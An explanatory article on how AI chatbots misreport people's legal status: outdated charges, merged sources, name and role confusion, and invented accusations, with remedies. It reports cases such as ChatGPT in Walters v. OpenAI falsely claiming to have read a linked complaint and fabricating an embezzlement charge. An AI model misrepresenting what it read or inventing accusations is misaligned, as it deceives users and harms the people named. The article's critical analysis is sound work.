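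The model has no information about the acquittal, but it could recognize that its information is old. Chatbot companies commonly include the current date in the instructions that accompany a conversation. A model that compares July 2026 with June 2025 can infer that the case may well have changed. It can't infer how the case ended, so it can only give the date of its information or search for something newer.

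A newer model would cover more verdicts but still miss some recent ones, because training text always stops some time before a model's release and people go on using the model for months afterwards. Even for Quorrie, a later cutoff may not be enough. Training text that ran to March 2026 would have included one story about the acquittal and nine about the charge, so the model might still have learned the charge better.

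### A search that finds only the charge

Suppose the chatbot searches the web instead. Ten stories about Quorrie now exist, and only one reports the acquittal. If the chatbot opened five at random, it would miss the acquittal half the time.

A search engine that favors recent pages would put the acquittal near the top, but one that favors pages resembling the question might put it near the bottom. A landlord who types "Quorrie school fire" is using words from the arrest stories, while the court's own record of the verdict may contain only a surname, a case number and the words "not guilty".

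A dismissal is probably harder to find than an acquittal. Reporters can plan to attend a trial because it has a set date, but a prosecutor can drop a charge at a short hearing that no reporter attends. The outcome is then recorded only in the court's docket, and a search of news sites will return accurate stories about the charge but none reporting that it was dropped.

### One answer from several dates

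A system that finds every relevant article can still make mistakes when it combines them. The local paper covered the indictment, guilty plea and appeal of Dorrit Valmeyer, the invented bookkeeper, as they happened. In June 2026 a chatbot reads all three stories and writes, "Valmeyer faces charges of theft, forgery and computer fraud. She pleaded guilty to forgery and is appealing her conviction."

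| Part of the answer | When it was true |
|---|---|
| She faces charges of theft and computer fraud | 21 March to 9 September 2025 |
| She faces a charge of forgery | 21 March to 9 September 2025, and again from 18 May 2026 |
| She pleaded guilty to forgery | From 9 September 2025, though the plea no longer stands after 18 May 2026 |
| She is appealing her conviction | 6 October 2025 to 18 May 2026 |

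A fact-checker who took the parts of the answer one at a time could trace each to a real article, but the answer as a whole was never true. It describes her as having three open charges and a conviction at the same time, which makes her position look worse than it ever was.

The present tense causes much of the trouble. When the reporter wrote "faces" and "is appealing", the words described the case in March and October 2025. If a model copies them into a new answer, readers will take them to describe the case in June 2026. "A grand jury indicted her on 21 March 2025" would still be accurate.

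### How often news reports the charge and not the outcome

Quorrie's nine-to-one ratio of stories is invented, but a count from Houston is close to it. Texas CJE's *How the Houston Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* (2022) analyzed 499 *Chronicle* articles from January 2015 to December 2021 about bond, which lets a defendant leave jail before trial. Of the 219 articles about particular defendants on bond, 196 (89%) focused on the allegation rather than how the case ended. Even if the other 23 all covered outcomes, there were more than eight stories about allegations for each one about an outcome.

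The analysts also identified 270 separate Harris County charges in the articles and checked their status. At the time of the analysis, 120 were still open. Of the 150 that were no longer open, prosecutors or judges had dismissed 83 (55%), while 49 had ended in a guilty plea or a jury verdict and 10 in deferred adjudication or a similar arrangement. Texas CJE's summary of the study says the newspaper "rarely, if ever" reported these dismissals, but gives no count.

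A 55% dismissal rate was not unusual for Houston. According to the same analysis, more than 57% of the 92,354 criminal cases that Harris County's courts closed in 2021 ended in dismissal. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts charges over several years and the other counts cases in a single year, but it doesn't suggest that the charges reported in the *Chronicle* were much stronger than other charges.

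Texas CJE is an advocacy group that supports bond reform, and its staff decided how to classify each article. The group studied one newspaper and only stories connected with bond. A story about someone rearrested while on bond inevitably comes early in a case, and the 120 open charges had no outcome to report. The imbalance in crime reporting as a whole could well be smaller than eight to one.

Other evidence supports this indirectly. Wenger and Dailey (2014) analyzed crime coverage in several newspapers and found that reporters overwhelmingly treated crimes as separate incidents and relied on a single source in 65% of the stories. CJR's *Why journalists need to think twice about reporting on arrests* (2019) describes two brothers charged with sexual assault in 2012. The case collapsed when their accuser recanted and pleaded guilty to falsifying her report. A local newspaper had run a brief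 article on the original charges. If that article were a model's only source on the brothers, its training data would include the accusation but not the outcome.

Getting from the Houston figures to a chatbot's answer takes several steps, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| News covers allegations far more often than outcomes | Measured, for one newspaper's bond stories |
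| Many of the reported charges end in dismissal | Measured, in the same sample |
| Training text has a similar imbalance | Inferred; it may also include court opinions, encyclopedias and later reports that give the outcome |
| A model trained on it tends to give the charge and omit the outcome | Inferred |
| A web search tends to return the charge and not the outcome | Inferred; the result depends on how the engine ranks pages |
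| Assistants give outdated facts about the news | Measured, but mostly on subjects other than court cases |

If the inferred steps hold, a model will be wrong much more often about someone whose arrest made the local news once than about a famous defendant. Reporters follow a famous defendant's case to the end, so the model has plenty of text about the verdict. An old charge can overstate or understate a person's current legal status, as Valmeyer's case showed, but overstatement would be more common in the Houston sample, where dismissals outnumbered pleas and verdicts combined.

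### The EBU and BBC study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, and each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

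The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using the free version of each product. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, and the study does not name the ones they used.

Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to these core questions, judging each by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so later changes in the news did not count against the assistant. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, at 31%, and 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

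That 20% includes every kind of factual error, among them altered quotations and wrong numbers. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate rate for it. Its examples do show old information reaching answers in several ways:

- Copilot told Canada's CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately reported a 2023 article, but Sweden joined in 2024.
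- Gemini, answering Radio France in May 2025, treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might happen. The White House page it cited had the correct information.
- Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, and in the same answer that he had died on 21 April 2025.

The NATO answer is clearly stale retrieval. The Trump answer could have come from old training text or from some other page, and the researchers could not look inside the system to find out. The Trump answer does show that retrieving a current source is not enough if the model then writes something else. The answer about the pope mixes two dates, as if a chatbot wrote that Quorrie was awaiting trial and also that a jury had acquitted him in February.

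Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, identified this mixing as a general weakness, writing in its analysis for the study that assistants covering a developing story "often combine information from articles published at different times". For example, 47% of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants struggled with such stories even after the facts had stopped changing, presumably because the early reports were still online. Early reports of an arrest also stay online, and a court case usually produces far fewer later articles to correct them.

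One of the study's examples involves Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent more than 38 years in prison for murder. In October 2025, the EBU listed his conviction as quashed. The BBC asked about him in one of its own additional questions, and ChatGPT answered that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still in progress. The BBC's evaluator called the answer materially unfair to the police because it implies that they waited for the court before looking for another suspect.

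So ChatGPT got the order of events wrong, but the evaluator did not fault what it said about Sullivan's own legal status. None of the study's other published examples clearly shows an assistant giving an outdated legal status either. In an answer about a Norwegian trial, ChatGPT named a child whom the country's newspapers had generally left unnamed, and Copilot refused to discuss another Norwegian case. The study is good evidence that assistants lose track of dates, but finding out how often they report an old charge as current will require a separate test.

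The test conditions could have pushed the results in either direction. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. With the blocks in place, an assistant may be unable to open the one article that reports a verdict. The organizers also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories. On the other hand, broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, and their journalists may be strict judges. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% to 40% between broadcasters, probably in part because the judges differed.

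On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, although ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. By the time the study appeared, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the study's error rates may be too high for current products. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

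### "What did Marine Le Pen do?"

One of the 30 core questions, "What did Marine Le Pen do?", was about a criminal case. A Paris court had convicted the French far-right politician of embezzling public funds about two months before the broadcasters asked the question. The faults the study reports in the answers concern wording and tone. Spain's RTVE objected that ChatGPT said Le Pen's party colleague Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". It also objected that ChatGPT stated in its own voice that Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics.

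An answer that was correct in June 2025 would be wrong today. The first court had sentenced Marine Le Pen to four years in prison, two of them under electronic monitoring, and barred her from public office for five years with immediate effect, which ruled her out of the 2027 presidential election. On 7 July 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but reduced the sentence, as Xinhua's *Paris appeal court upholds guilty conviction of far-right leader Marine Le Pen* (2026) reports. The new sentence was three years, with two suspended and one under electronic monitoring, and a ban of 45 months, with 30 suspended. This meant she could in principle run again.

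The case changed again within about a day. Euronews' *Paris court clears way for Le Pen presidential bid* (2026), published on 7 July, said in its headline that she would have an ankle tag. By the following morning Le Pen was taking the case to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and RTL's *Marine Le Pen joue-t-elle la montre avant la présidentielle* (2026) explained that this appeal suspends the sentence, including the tag. A chatbot that relied on the first day's coverage would report the conviction correctly but wrongly treat the sentence as in force.

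*Le Pen face à une échéance judiciaire clé avant la présidentielle* (24matins, 2026) reports that, as of 17 October 2026, the appeal court had convicted Le Pen of embezzling European public funds, but the conviction was not yet final and her further appeal had suspended the sentence. The Cour de cassation was due to consider on 16 December 2026 whether to refer constitutional questions in the case to France's Constitutional Council. The court does not retry the facts, but if it rejects her appeal, the conviction becomes final and the sentence can take effect. *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen* (LCP, 2026) reports that the court announced in July that it might rule by early April 2027, though the timetable could change. The first round of the presidential election is on 18 April.

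### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to put a date in every sentence about legal status. "Prosecutors charged Quorrie with arson on 4 June 2025" is still true after his acquittal, while "Quorrie faces an arson charge" is not. Even without the verdict, a landlord who sees the date knows that the information is more than a year old and that there may be more to find.

The date attached to a claim has to be the right one. "As of July 2026, Quorrie faces an arson charge" is worse than the undated version, because it presents old information as current. A system can easily make this mistake when it has today's date but the source is undated. A page's publication date can also mislead, since a site may republish an old story or change one line of it. The safest date is that of the event, followed by the date of the latest source that confirms the status.

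A second remedy is to prefer the latest court source over older news. This would have corrected the answer about Valmeyer, because the appeal decision of May 2026 overrides everything before it. It would also help when news sites keep repeating an early report, since a new article can give an outdated legal status. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the study, says that all the facts in an answer should be up to date. By that standard, an answer that accurately reports an old article can still be wrong, and the toolkit lists Copilot's NATO answer as an error.

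But the latest judgment may not show where a case stands now. A system that relied on the Paris judgment of 7 July 2026 would report that Le Pen has to spend a year under electronic monitoring, and miss the appeal that suspended the sentence. It needs to find the latest decision and check whether either side has filed anything since. Court records are also harder to search than news, many are not online, and extracting an outcome from them is difficult. For an obscure defendant, the local paper may be the only source that a chatbot can open.

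When a search turns up no outcome, the answer should say so: "News reports from June 2025 say that prosecutors charged Quorrie with arson. I found no report of how the case ended." This is the most useful remedy for people like Quorrie because it works even when the verdict can't be found. It also warns the landlord not to assume a conviction, since fewer than half of the closed charges in the Houston sample ended in one.

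Current assistants may not do this reliably. A BBC evaluator in the EBU study complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know". Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information on a subject RTP had published articles about. In another answer, Perplexity found no mention of an alleged event in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened. The same reasoning about Quorrie would turn "no verdict found" into "still awaiting trial", or into "never convicted", which is true of him but would not follow from the search. The assistant therefore has to say what its search found without inferring the status of the case.

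There is also an argument for leaving the charge out. Texas CJE recommends that news organizations protect the identities of people who have only been arrested or accused, partly because reporters rarely return to report the outcome. Even if a chatbot carefully dates a year-old charge against a caretaker, a landlord who reads it may look no further. Leaving it out may be fairer when the person is private, the landlord has not asked about crime, and the search has found no outcome. When the person is a candidate for president, voters have a strong reason to know about the case, and the answer should give the latest status with its date.

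## When a real conviction or charge is attached to the wrong person

A report of a conviction can be current, correctly dated and properly sourced, and still name the wrong person. Suppose D. Valmeyer, a fictional dentist, applies to rent a flat, and a chatbot tells the landlord that "Valmeyer, a dentist, pleaded guilty to forgery in Kestrel County on 9 September 2025". The guilty plea is real, but Dorrit Valmeyer, the bookkeeper, entered it.

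In name confusion, two people have the same or a similar name, and a system treats pages about both of them as pages about one person. In role confusion, the system identifies the right person and the right case but gives that person the defendant's status when they had another role, such as witness, whistleblower or reporter. For example, a system might say that Corwin Tesselby, the fictional club treasurer who reported the missing money, had pleaded guilty to forgery. The two errors look alike to the person they harm, but they probably have different causes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

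### How each confusion could arise

Training text doesn't give each person a unique identifier. A model learns which words tend to appear together, so everything written about any Valmeyer affects what it will write after that name. It can confuse two people even if no page mentions both. Some pages connect "Valmeyer" with a dental practice and others connect it with forgery, so the model may associate the name with both. If newspapers wrote far more about the bookkeeper, her record may dominate what the model writes after the name.

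In role confusion, both people appear in the same articles. Tesselby's name is in nearly every story about the rowing club, a few words from "forgery" and "pleaded guilty", and only the grammar shows that he made the report and Valmeyer pleaded guilty. A model that saw a handful of these stories in training might learn that Tesselby is connected to the forgery case but not what he did in it. When someone asks about him, the model may describe him as the defendant, because crime stories are mostly about defendants.

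Retrieval can also produce these errors. Search engines match different spellings of a name, so a search for one person may return pages about two, and the model that writes the answer may treat them all as being about the person the user named. The wording of the question can make this worse. No page reports the arrest of a dentist called Valmeyer, so a search for "Valmeyer dentist arrest" will return the nearest match, which is the bookkeeper's arrest. Snippets, the short extracts that a search engine takes from a page, can cause role confusion. For example, "Tesselby … forgery … pleaded guilty on Tuesday" does not show who pleaded guilty.

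All of this is conjecture when applied to a particular wrong answer. In the known cases, the only evidence is the answers themselves and a real second person or case that the wrong details seem to fit. None of the companies involved appears to have published an account of how its system made the error.

### Battle v. Microsoft

Jeffery Battle, of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft on 7 July 2023 without a lawyer. According to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion of 23 October 2024 in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, he alleged that the Bing search engine and the Copilot chatbot both confused him with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. He brought seven claims, including libel, negligence and product liability. Wang and Musser's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* describes a case that matches his, in which a search engine that used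 GPT-4 to summarize its results merged a professor with a similarly named convicted terrorist.

The judge sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the lawsuit without deciding whether Microsoft's products produced the statements or whether the statements were defamatory. Microsoft's terms of use require American customers to take disputes about its services, including Bing and Copilot, to a private arbitrator. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and according to Microsoft, he clicked to accept the latest version of those terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he filed the lawsuit. Battle argued that his claims fell outside the arbitration clause, but the judge disagreed. Arbitration is usually confidential, so the public may never learn how the dispute ended.

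If Battle's account is accurate, this is the clearest known example of name confusion involving a criminal record, because the only connection between the two men in the opinion is their names. The names were similar but not identical, so a system that required an exact match would not have confused the two men. But it would also have missed every page where a reporter misspelled the name of the person the user wanted.

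Name confusion is also hard for a reader to catch. The cited source reports a real conviction under almost the same name, so a reader who checks it may become more confident in the error.

The University of Technology Sydney reported in July 2026 that the Munich Regional Court had issued a preliminary ruling against Google over a similar mix-up involving companies (UTS, 2026). The ruling concerned AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Two Munich publishers had complained. People who searched for them and followed Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" saw a summary that falsely linked the publishers to scams by attaching to them a warning notice about another company.

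According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the court found that the overviews combined and rewrote information from other sources and made claims that the cited sources did not support. Google planned to appeal. The ruling is the best available evidence that merging search results can move an accusation from one party to another, because the court compared the summary with its sources. It also fits the conjecture about leading questions, since adding "scam" to a search brings in pages about scams whether or not they concern the company.

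### Brian Hood

Brian Hood worked at Note Printing Australia, an arm of the country's central bank, and helped expose a scheme to bribe foreign officials. ChatGPT, however, described him as one of the offenders. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that ChatGPT said Hood had pleaded guilty, been convicted of paying bribes and been sentenced to prison.

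Hood, by then mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, heard about these answers from members of the public. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reported on 5 April that Hood said he had never been in prison. His lawyers said that prosecutors had never charged him and that he was the person who had raised the alarm. In late March they had written to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, giving it 28 days to correct the errors or face a lawsuit. He had not sued by 17 April, when Sands' article appeared. At that point, the evidence came from his lawyers' account and the reporters' own checks, and no court had ruled on what ChatGPT had written.

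The details that identify Hood in these answers are correct, including his employer and the scandal, but his role in it is reversed. ChatGPT at that time normally answered without searching the web, so the error almost certainly came from what the model had retained in training. Neither article establishes whether the guilty plea and prison sentence belonged to a real defendant in the case. The model may have taken them from someone else's record, or it may have treated Hood as a defendant and made up a typical outcome.

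### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on criminal trials around Tübingen, in southern Germany. In August 2024 the German broadcaster SWR reported that when he entered his own name into Copilot, it described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler. Those offenses and histories belonged to people whose trials he had covered. Wang and Musser also mention the case without naming him, describing a court reporter whom a chatbot accused of child molestation.

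Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the Tübingen prosecutors declined to pursue it because they could not identify a human author of the statements. Their decision did not settle whether the statements were true, and nobody seems to have argued that they were. The evidence for this case comes from press reports and Bernklau's own record of the answers.

A reporter is an unusual victim of role confusion because the articles carry his name in the byline but are not about him. German newspapers commonly withhold the surnames of defendants who are not public figures, so in a typical court report the journalist's may be the only full name near the description of the crime. A model that links the offense to the most prominent name on the page would identify the reporter as the offender. If this guess is right, the custom, which protects defendants, increases the risk to court reporters, and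 those in countries that follow it should be especially exposed. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. In the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, which dramatizes his story, the FBI sends Keene, himself a prisoner, to win the confidence of a suspected serial killer. Articles about the series therefore mention Keene alongside murders he was helping to investigate.

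Keene sued Google in Illinois, and the case moved to federal court in Chicago in September 2025. He alleges that AI Overviews repeatedly gave him a criminal record that was not his. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes these statements from the amended complaint of 14 October 2026:

| Date, according to Keene | What he alleges Google's answer stated | Type of error, if he is right |
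|---|---|---|
| 24 to 30 May 2025 | He "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia" | Probably another person's sentence |
| Later in the same period | He is serving a life sentence for the murders of three women | Probably another person's sentence |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Probably another person's sentence |
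| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | Overstatement that adds guns |
| 27 September 2026 | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | Overstatement of his part |
| 28 September 2026 | A court sentenced him to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | Overstatement that adds weapons |

The last three errors differ in kind from the others. Bot Mutiny reports denials that Keene ever sold guns, was ever charged with or convicted of a weapons crime, or was ever a kingpin, but none of these denials concerns drugs as such. So the later answers may describe the right man and exaggerate his past, while those about a life sentence appear to describe somebody else. The answers also contradict each other, since a man serving life in June 2026 can't also be a former dealer whose ten-year sentence began in 1996. Google's system may have written each answer from scratch,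 using whichever pages it found.

The most likely explanation for the life sentence is that the model confused Keene with the man he informed on. The mention of a specific town, Butner, suggests that the answer drew on a real person's record, although models also invent such details. The name may also have contributed, if there is another James Keene with a record. According to Keene, Google apologized to him privately and called the statements an "unknown error" of its AI platform. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article cited in the first answer did not support it, which would match the Munich court's finding about the sources in its case.

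In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the lawsuit proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that Google published the statements or that they were false. Google had argued that its AI Overviews were not statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". It made a similar argument on 12 January 2026 in an Illinois case that appears to be this one, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must show that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

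Even specialist coverage can blur the difference between an allegation and a finding. Bot Mutiny's article states plainly that Keene's claims are unproven, but it also links to an earlier report on the September ruling, and the summary beside that link presents his allegation as fact. The summary describes a lawsuit filed after AI Overviews "falsely claimed" that Keene was a serial killer. A chatbot that retrieved only that line could tell users that a court had found against Google.

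Libel is the only claim in the amended complaint, which adds the statements from 2026. Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that the false answers continued until at least late September 2026. The complaint puts the amount in dispute at no less than $2.5 million on its first page and later asks for "$250.000.000", which seems to mean $250 million. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the parties had earlier estimated that a trial would take about a week. As of 15 October 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google to the amended complaint on the court's docket.

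### Recall, merging and single documents

These cases contrast sharply with the results for summaries of a single article. In ReTold-2k, the test of rewritten news, the judging models found no summary that had swapped the perpetrator and the victim, although the summarizing models often left out who had made a claim. A supplied article states each person's part in the case and rarely mentions a second person with the same name, and the model can refer to it while writing.

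None of the known wrong-person cases seems to have involved a single document.

| Case | Probable origin of the answer | Probable confusion | What a court or prosecutor has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Merged search results | Name | The judge sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, with no finding on the statements |
| Hood | Training alone | Role | No lawsuit as of 17 April 2023 |
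| Bernklau | Search results, perhaps with training | Role | Prosecutors declined to pursue his complaint |
| Keene | Search results, perhaps with training | Role | The judge let part of the claim proceed in September 2026, with no finding on the statements |
| Munich publishers | Merged search results | One company's warning attached to others | The court made a preliminary finding that the cited sources did not support the claims |

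The pattern suggests that the risk comes mainly from recall and from merging several sources, but the comparison is weak. ChatGPT's answers about Hood came from an early 2023 model, while ReTold-2k used models from about three years later, which may be better at keeping people apart. Swapping an attacker and a victim is a cruder mistake than treating a witness or a reporter as a defendant, and the judging models were not told to look for the second kind. A long judgment with several defendants, including two brothers with the same surname, would be a much harder test than a news story.

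The cases also come from people who noticed the error and complained. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of lawsuits over false AI statements, lists two of its entries as the eighth and ninth such claims in US courts. These are too few to show how often wrong-person errors occur. Most people never ask a chatbot about themselves, and a rejected tenant may never learn that a landlord asked one about them. The known victims include a mayor, a journalist and the subject of a television series, all of whom had a public profile and some reason to check.

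Search should in principle protect people like Hood better than people like Battle. For Battle, searching brings the other man's conviction into the answer. For Hood, any decent article about the bribery case identifies him as the whistleblower, so a model that reads one has the correct answer. But Copilot and AI Overviews both use search, and Bernklau's and Keene's allegations suggest that it did not protect them. The models may have read only snippets of the articles, or they may have relied on their training despite the pages they found. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by inventing a case with a whistleblower and a namesake, and giving the same model one full article, then several, then only snippets.

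### Matching on more than a name

A system can guard against name confusion by requiring more than a name before it attributes a criminal record to someone. The other identifying details that news reports most often give are age, place, occupation and middle name.

Suppose 300 adults in a country share a name. Their ages span about sixty years, so knowing the person's age to within a year narrows the group to about five. If the report also names a state that holds 2% of the population, the chance that a second person fits all the details is about one in ten. Adding an occupation reduces that chance much further. A match on the name alone is very weak evidence, and the system cannot strengthen it by counting pages, because forty articles about a convicted man and one about his namesake show only that the convicted man is better known.

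A conflicting detail should count for more than a matching one. Dorrit Valmeyer was 46 when deputies arrested her in March 2025, so a page about a 31-year-old dentist describes someone else even if both live in Kestrel County. A difference in occupation or address is weaker evidence, because people change jobs and move.

The details needed to tell people apart are often missing. A short crime report may give a name, an age and a town, while a dentist's website gives a name and a photograph. American federal court filings generally show only a person's year of birth, to protect privacy. The user may also have typed only a name. Reliable matching has a real drawback, because a system would have to collect more personal information about everyone it is asked about, including people with no criminal record.

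Matching also doesn't prevent role confusion. Hood's name, employer and dates all fitted the bribery case because he was part of it. Before writing that someone was convicted, the system should find a source that reports that person's conviction. An article about a conviction that only mentions the person is not enough. Applied properly, this check would have stopped the answers about Hood and Bernklau, and also the one about Keene if Wikipedia did not support it. The check depends on the model reading the source correctly, but the ReTold-2k result suggests that models usually can when they have the whole article.

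### Declining to merge

When the details don't show whether two records are about the same person, the system can keep them separate. The landlord's chatbot might answer, "I found a dentist named D. Valmeyer, and separate reports about a bookkeeper named Dorrit Valmeyer. Nothing I found shows that they are the same person." The landlord can then ask the applicant for a middle name or date of birth.

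Treating the bookkeeper and the dentist as different people can also be a mistake. If the bookkeeper had retrained as a dentist, the answer would leave out a real court case. But the landlord could correct that mistake by supplying one more fact, whereas an answer that merged the two would give no sign that another fact was needed. For a criminal record, it makes sense to require strong evidence that two descriptions refer to the same person, and to accept some missed connections.

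Even a careful answer can harm the dentist by putting their name beside an unrelated forgery case. An anxious landlord may reject the dentist's application to be safe. If the user asked only about opening hours or qualifications, the system should not mention the bookkeeper. If the user asked about a criminal record, the system could answer that it found none it can connect to the dentist, and mention the bookkeeper only when the user is likely to find the same reports and confuse the two people.

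Correcting errors after someone complains is a poor substitute for either precaution. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Sands that what a model has learned is hidden in "huge lists of numbers", which makes it hard to correct one falsehood. A system that searches the web can remove a bad source, but it may repeat the claim from other pages or in different words, as Keene alleges happened for sixteen months after his first complaint. A company can also block a name completely. That would stop the false claims, but users could no longer look up what a whistleblower like Hood did, or find anyone else with his name.

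## Invented accusations, and whether models lean toward guilt

Some accusations that chatbots produce have no source, so restoring a dropped "alleged" or finding a later verdict can't correct them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), earlier American lawsuits over AI output alleged that the AI had either invented claims entirely or, as in Battle's case, merged two people into one. Two suits from June 2026 allege only that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents.

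### How a model fills a gap

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Suppose a model has retained that a court convicted Dorrit Valmeyer, the invented bookkeeper, of forgery, and a user asks how long her prison sentence was, though no article mentions one. Many court stories follow "convicted of forgery" with a number of years, so "three years" is a likely continuation. It becomes more likely because the user has assumed that there was a sentence. Once the model has written "the judge sentenced her to", almost the only likely continuation is a length of time.

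Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training tends to teach models to guess when it could teach them to say they don't know. This is because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 2.2 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 75% sure. They recommend that the main tests adopt penalties of this kind and state them in the instructions.

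The same paper helps explain why obscure people are at greater risk. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there just once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The outcome of a minor criminal case is a similar kind of fact, since one local story may be the only report of it. But a verdict has only a few possible answers, compared with 365 for a birthday, so a model that always answers "convicted" will often be right by luck, and ordinary test scoring would do little to discourage this.

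### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answer a question or decline it. One group of internal features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) is active by default and pushes the model toward saying that it can't answer. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress that group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

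The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written. The familiar name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found comparable signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in Google's Gemma models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024).

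None of these experiments involved crime. If the same mechanism applies to claims about crime, the people most at risk of an invented accusation would be those whose names appear often enough in a model's training data for it to recognize them, but about whom it has retained little, such as a local official or a radio host.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state, alleging that the attorney general's office had violated the foundation's rights during an investigation. Walters was not a party to the suit or accused of anything in it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist and a member of the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*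 (2024) goes through the chat logs step by step. It is one side's account, but it cites the logs and sworn testimony throughout.

Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave only a link to the document. His version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and it said so in its first reply. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement, without giving a name. Riehl asked again whether it could read the document, and it answered yes and identified the defendant as Mark Walters.

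Riehl asked more questions, and ChatGPT added details, including a passage supposedly copied from the complaint and a case number that belonged to an unrelated case. When Riehl objected that none of this matched the document, ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

The two conversations involved the same user, day and lawsuit, and differed mainly in whether the model had the text. The model identified the parties correctly when it had the text, but otherwise produced a stock story about a nonprofit whose treasurer steals the money. It added Walters's name only later. He had acted as a spokesperson for the foundation, so the model may simply have associated his name with the group, but nobody has established this.

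Riehl and Walters entered the same words again the next day and could not reproduce the error. Chatbots usually choose among likely continuations partly at random, so an invented accusation can appear once, to one person, and leave no trace outside that person's chat history. A test that asks a model each question only once would miss many such errors.

Riehl, a friend of Walters, could see that the accusation did not fit the document. He knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, found no reports of embezzlement when he looked, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. Yet he testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT might be describing another lawsuit against Walters, from files that were not public.

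Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, without a trial (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*, 2025).

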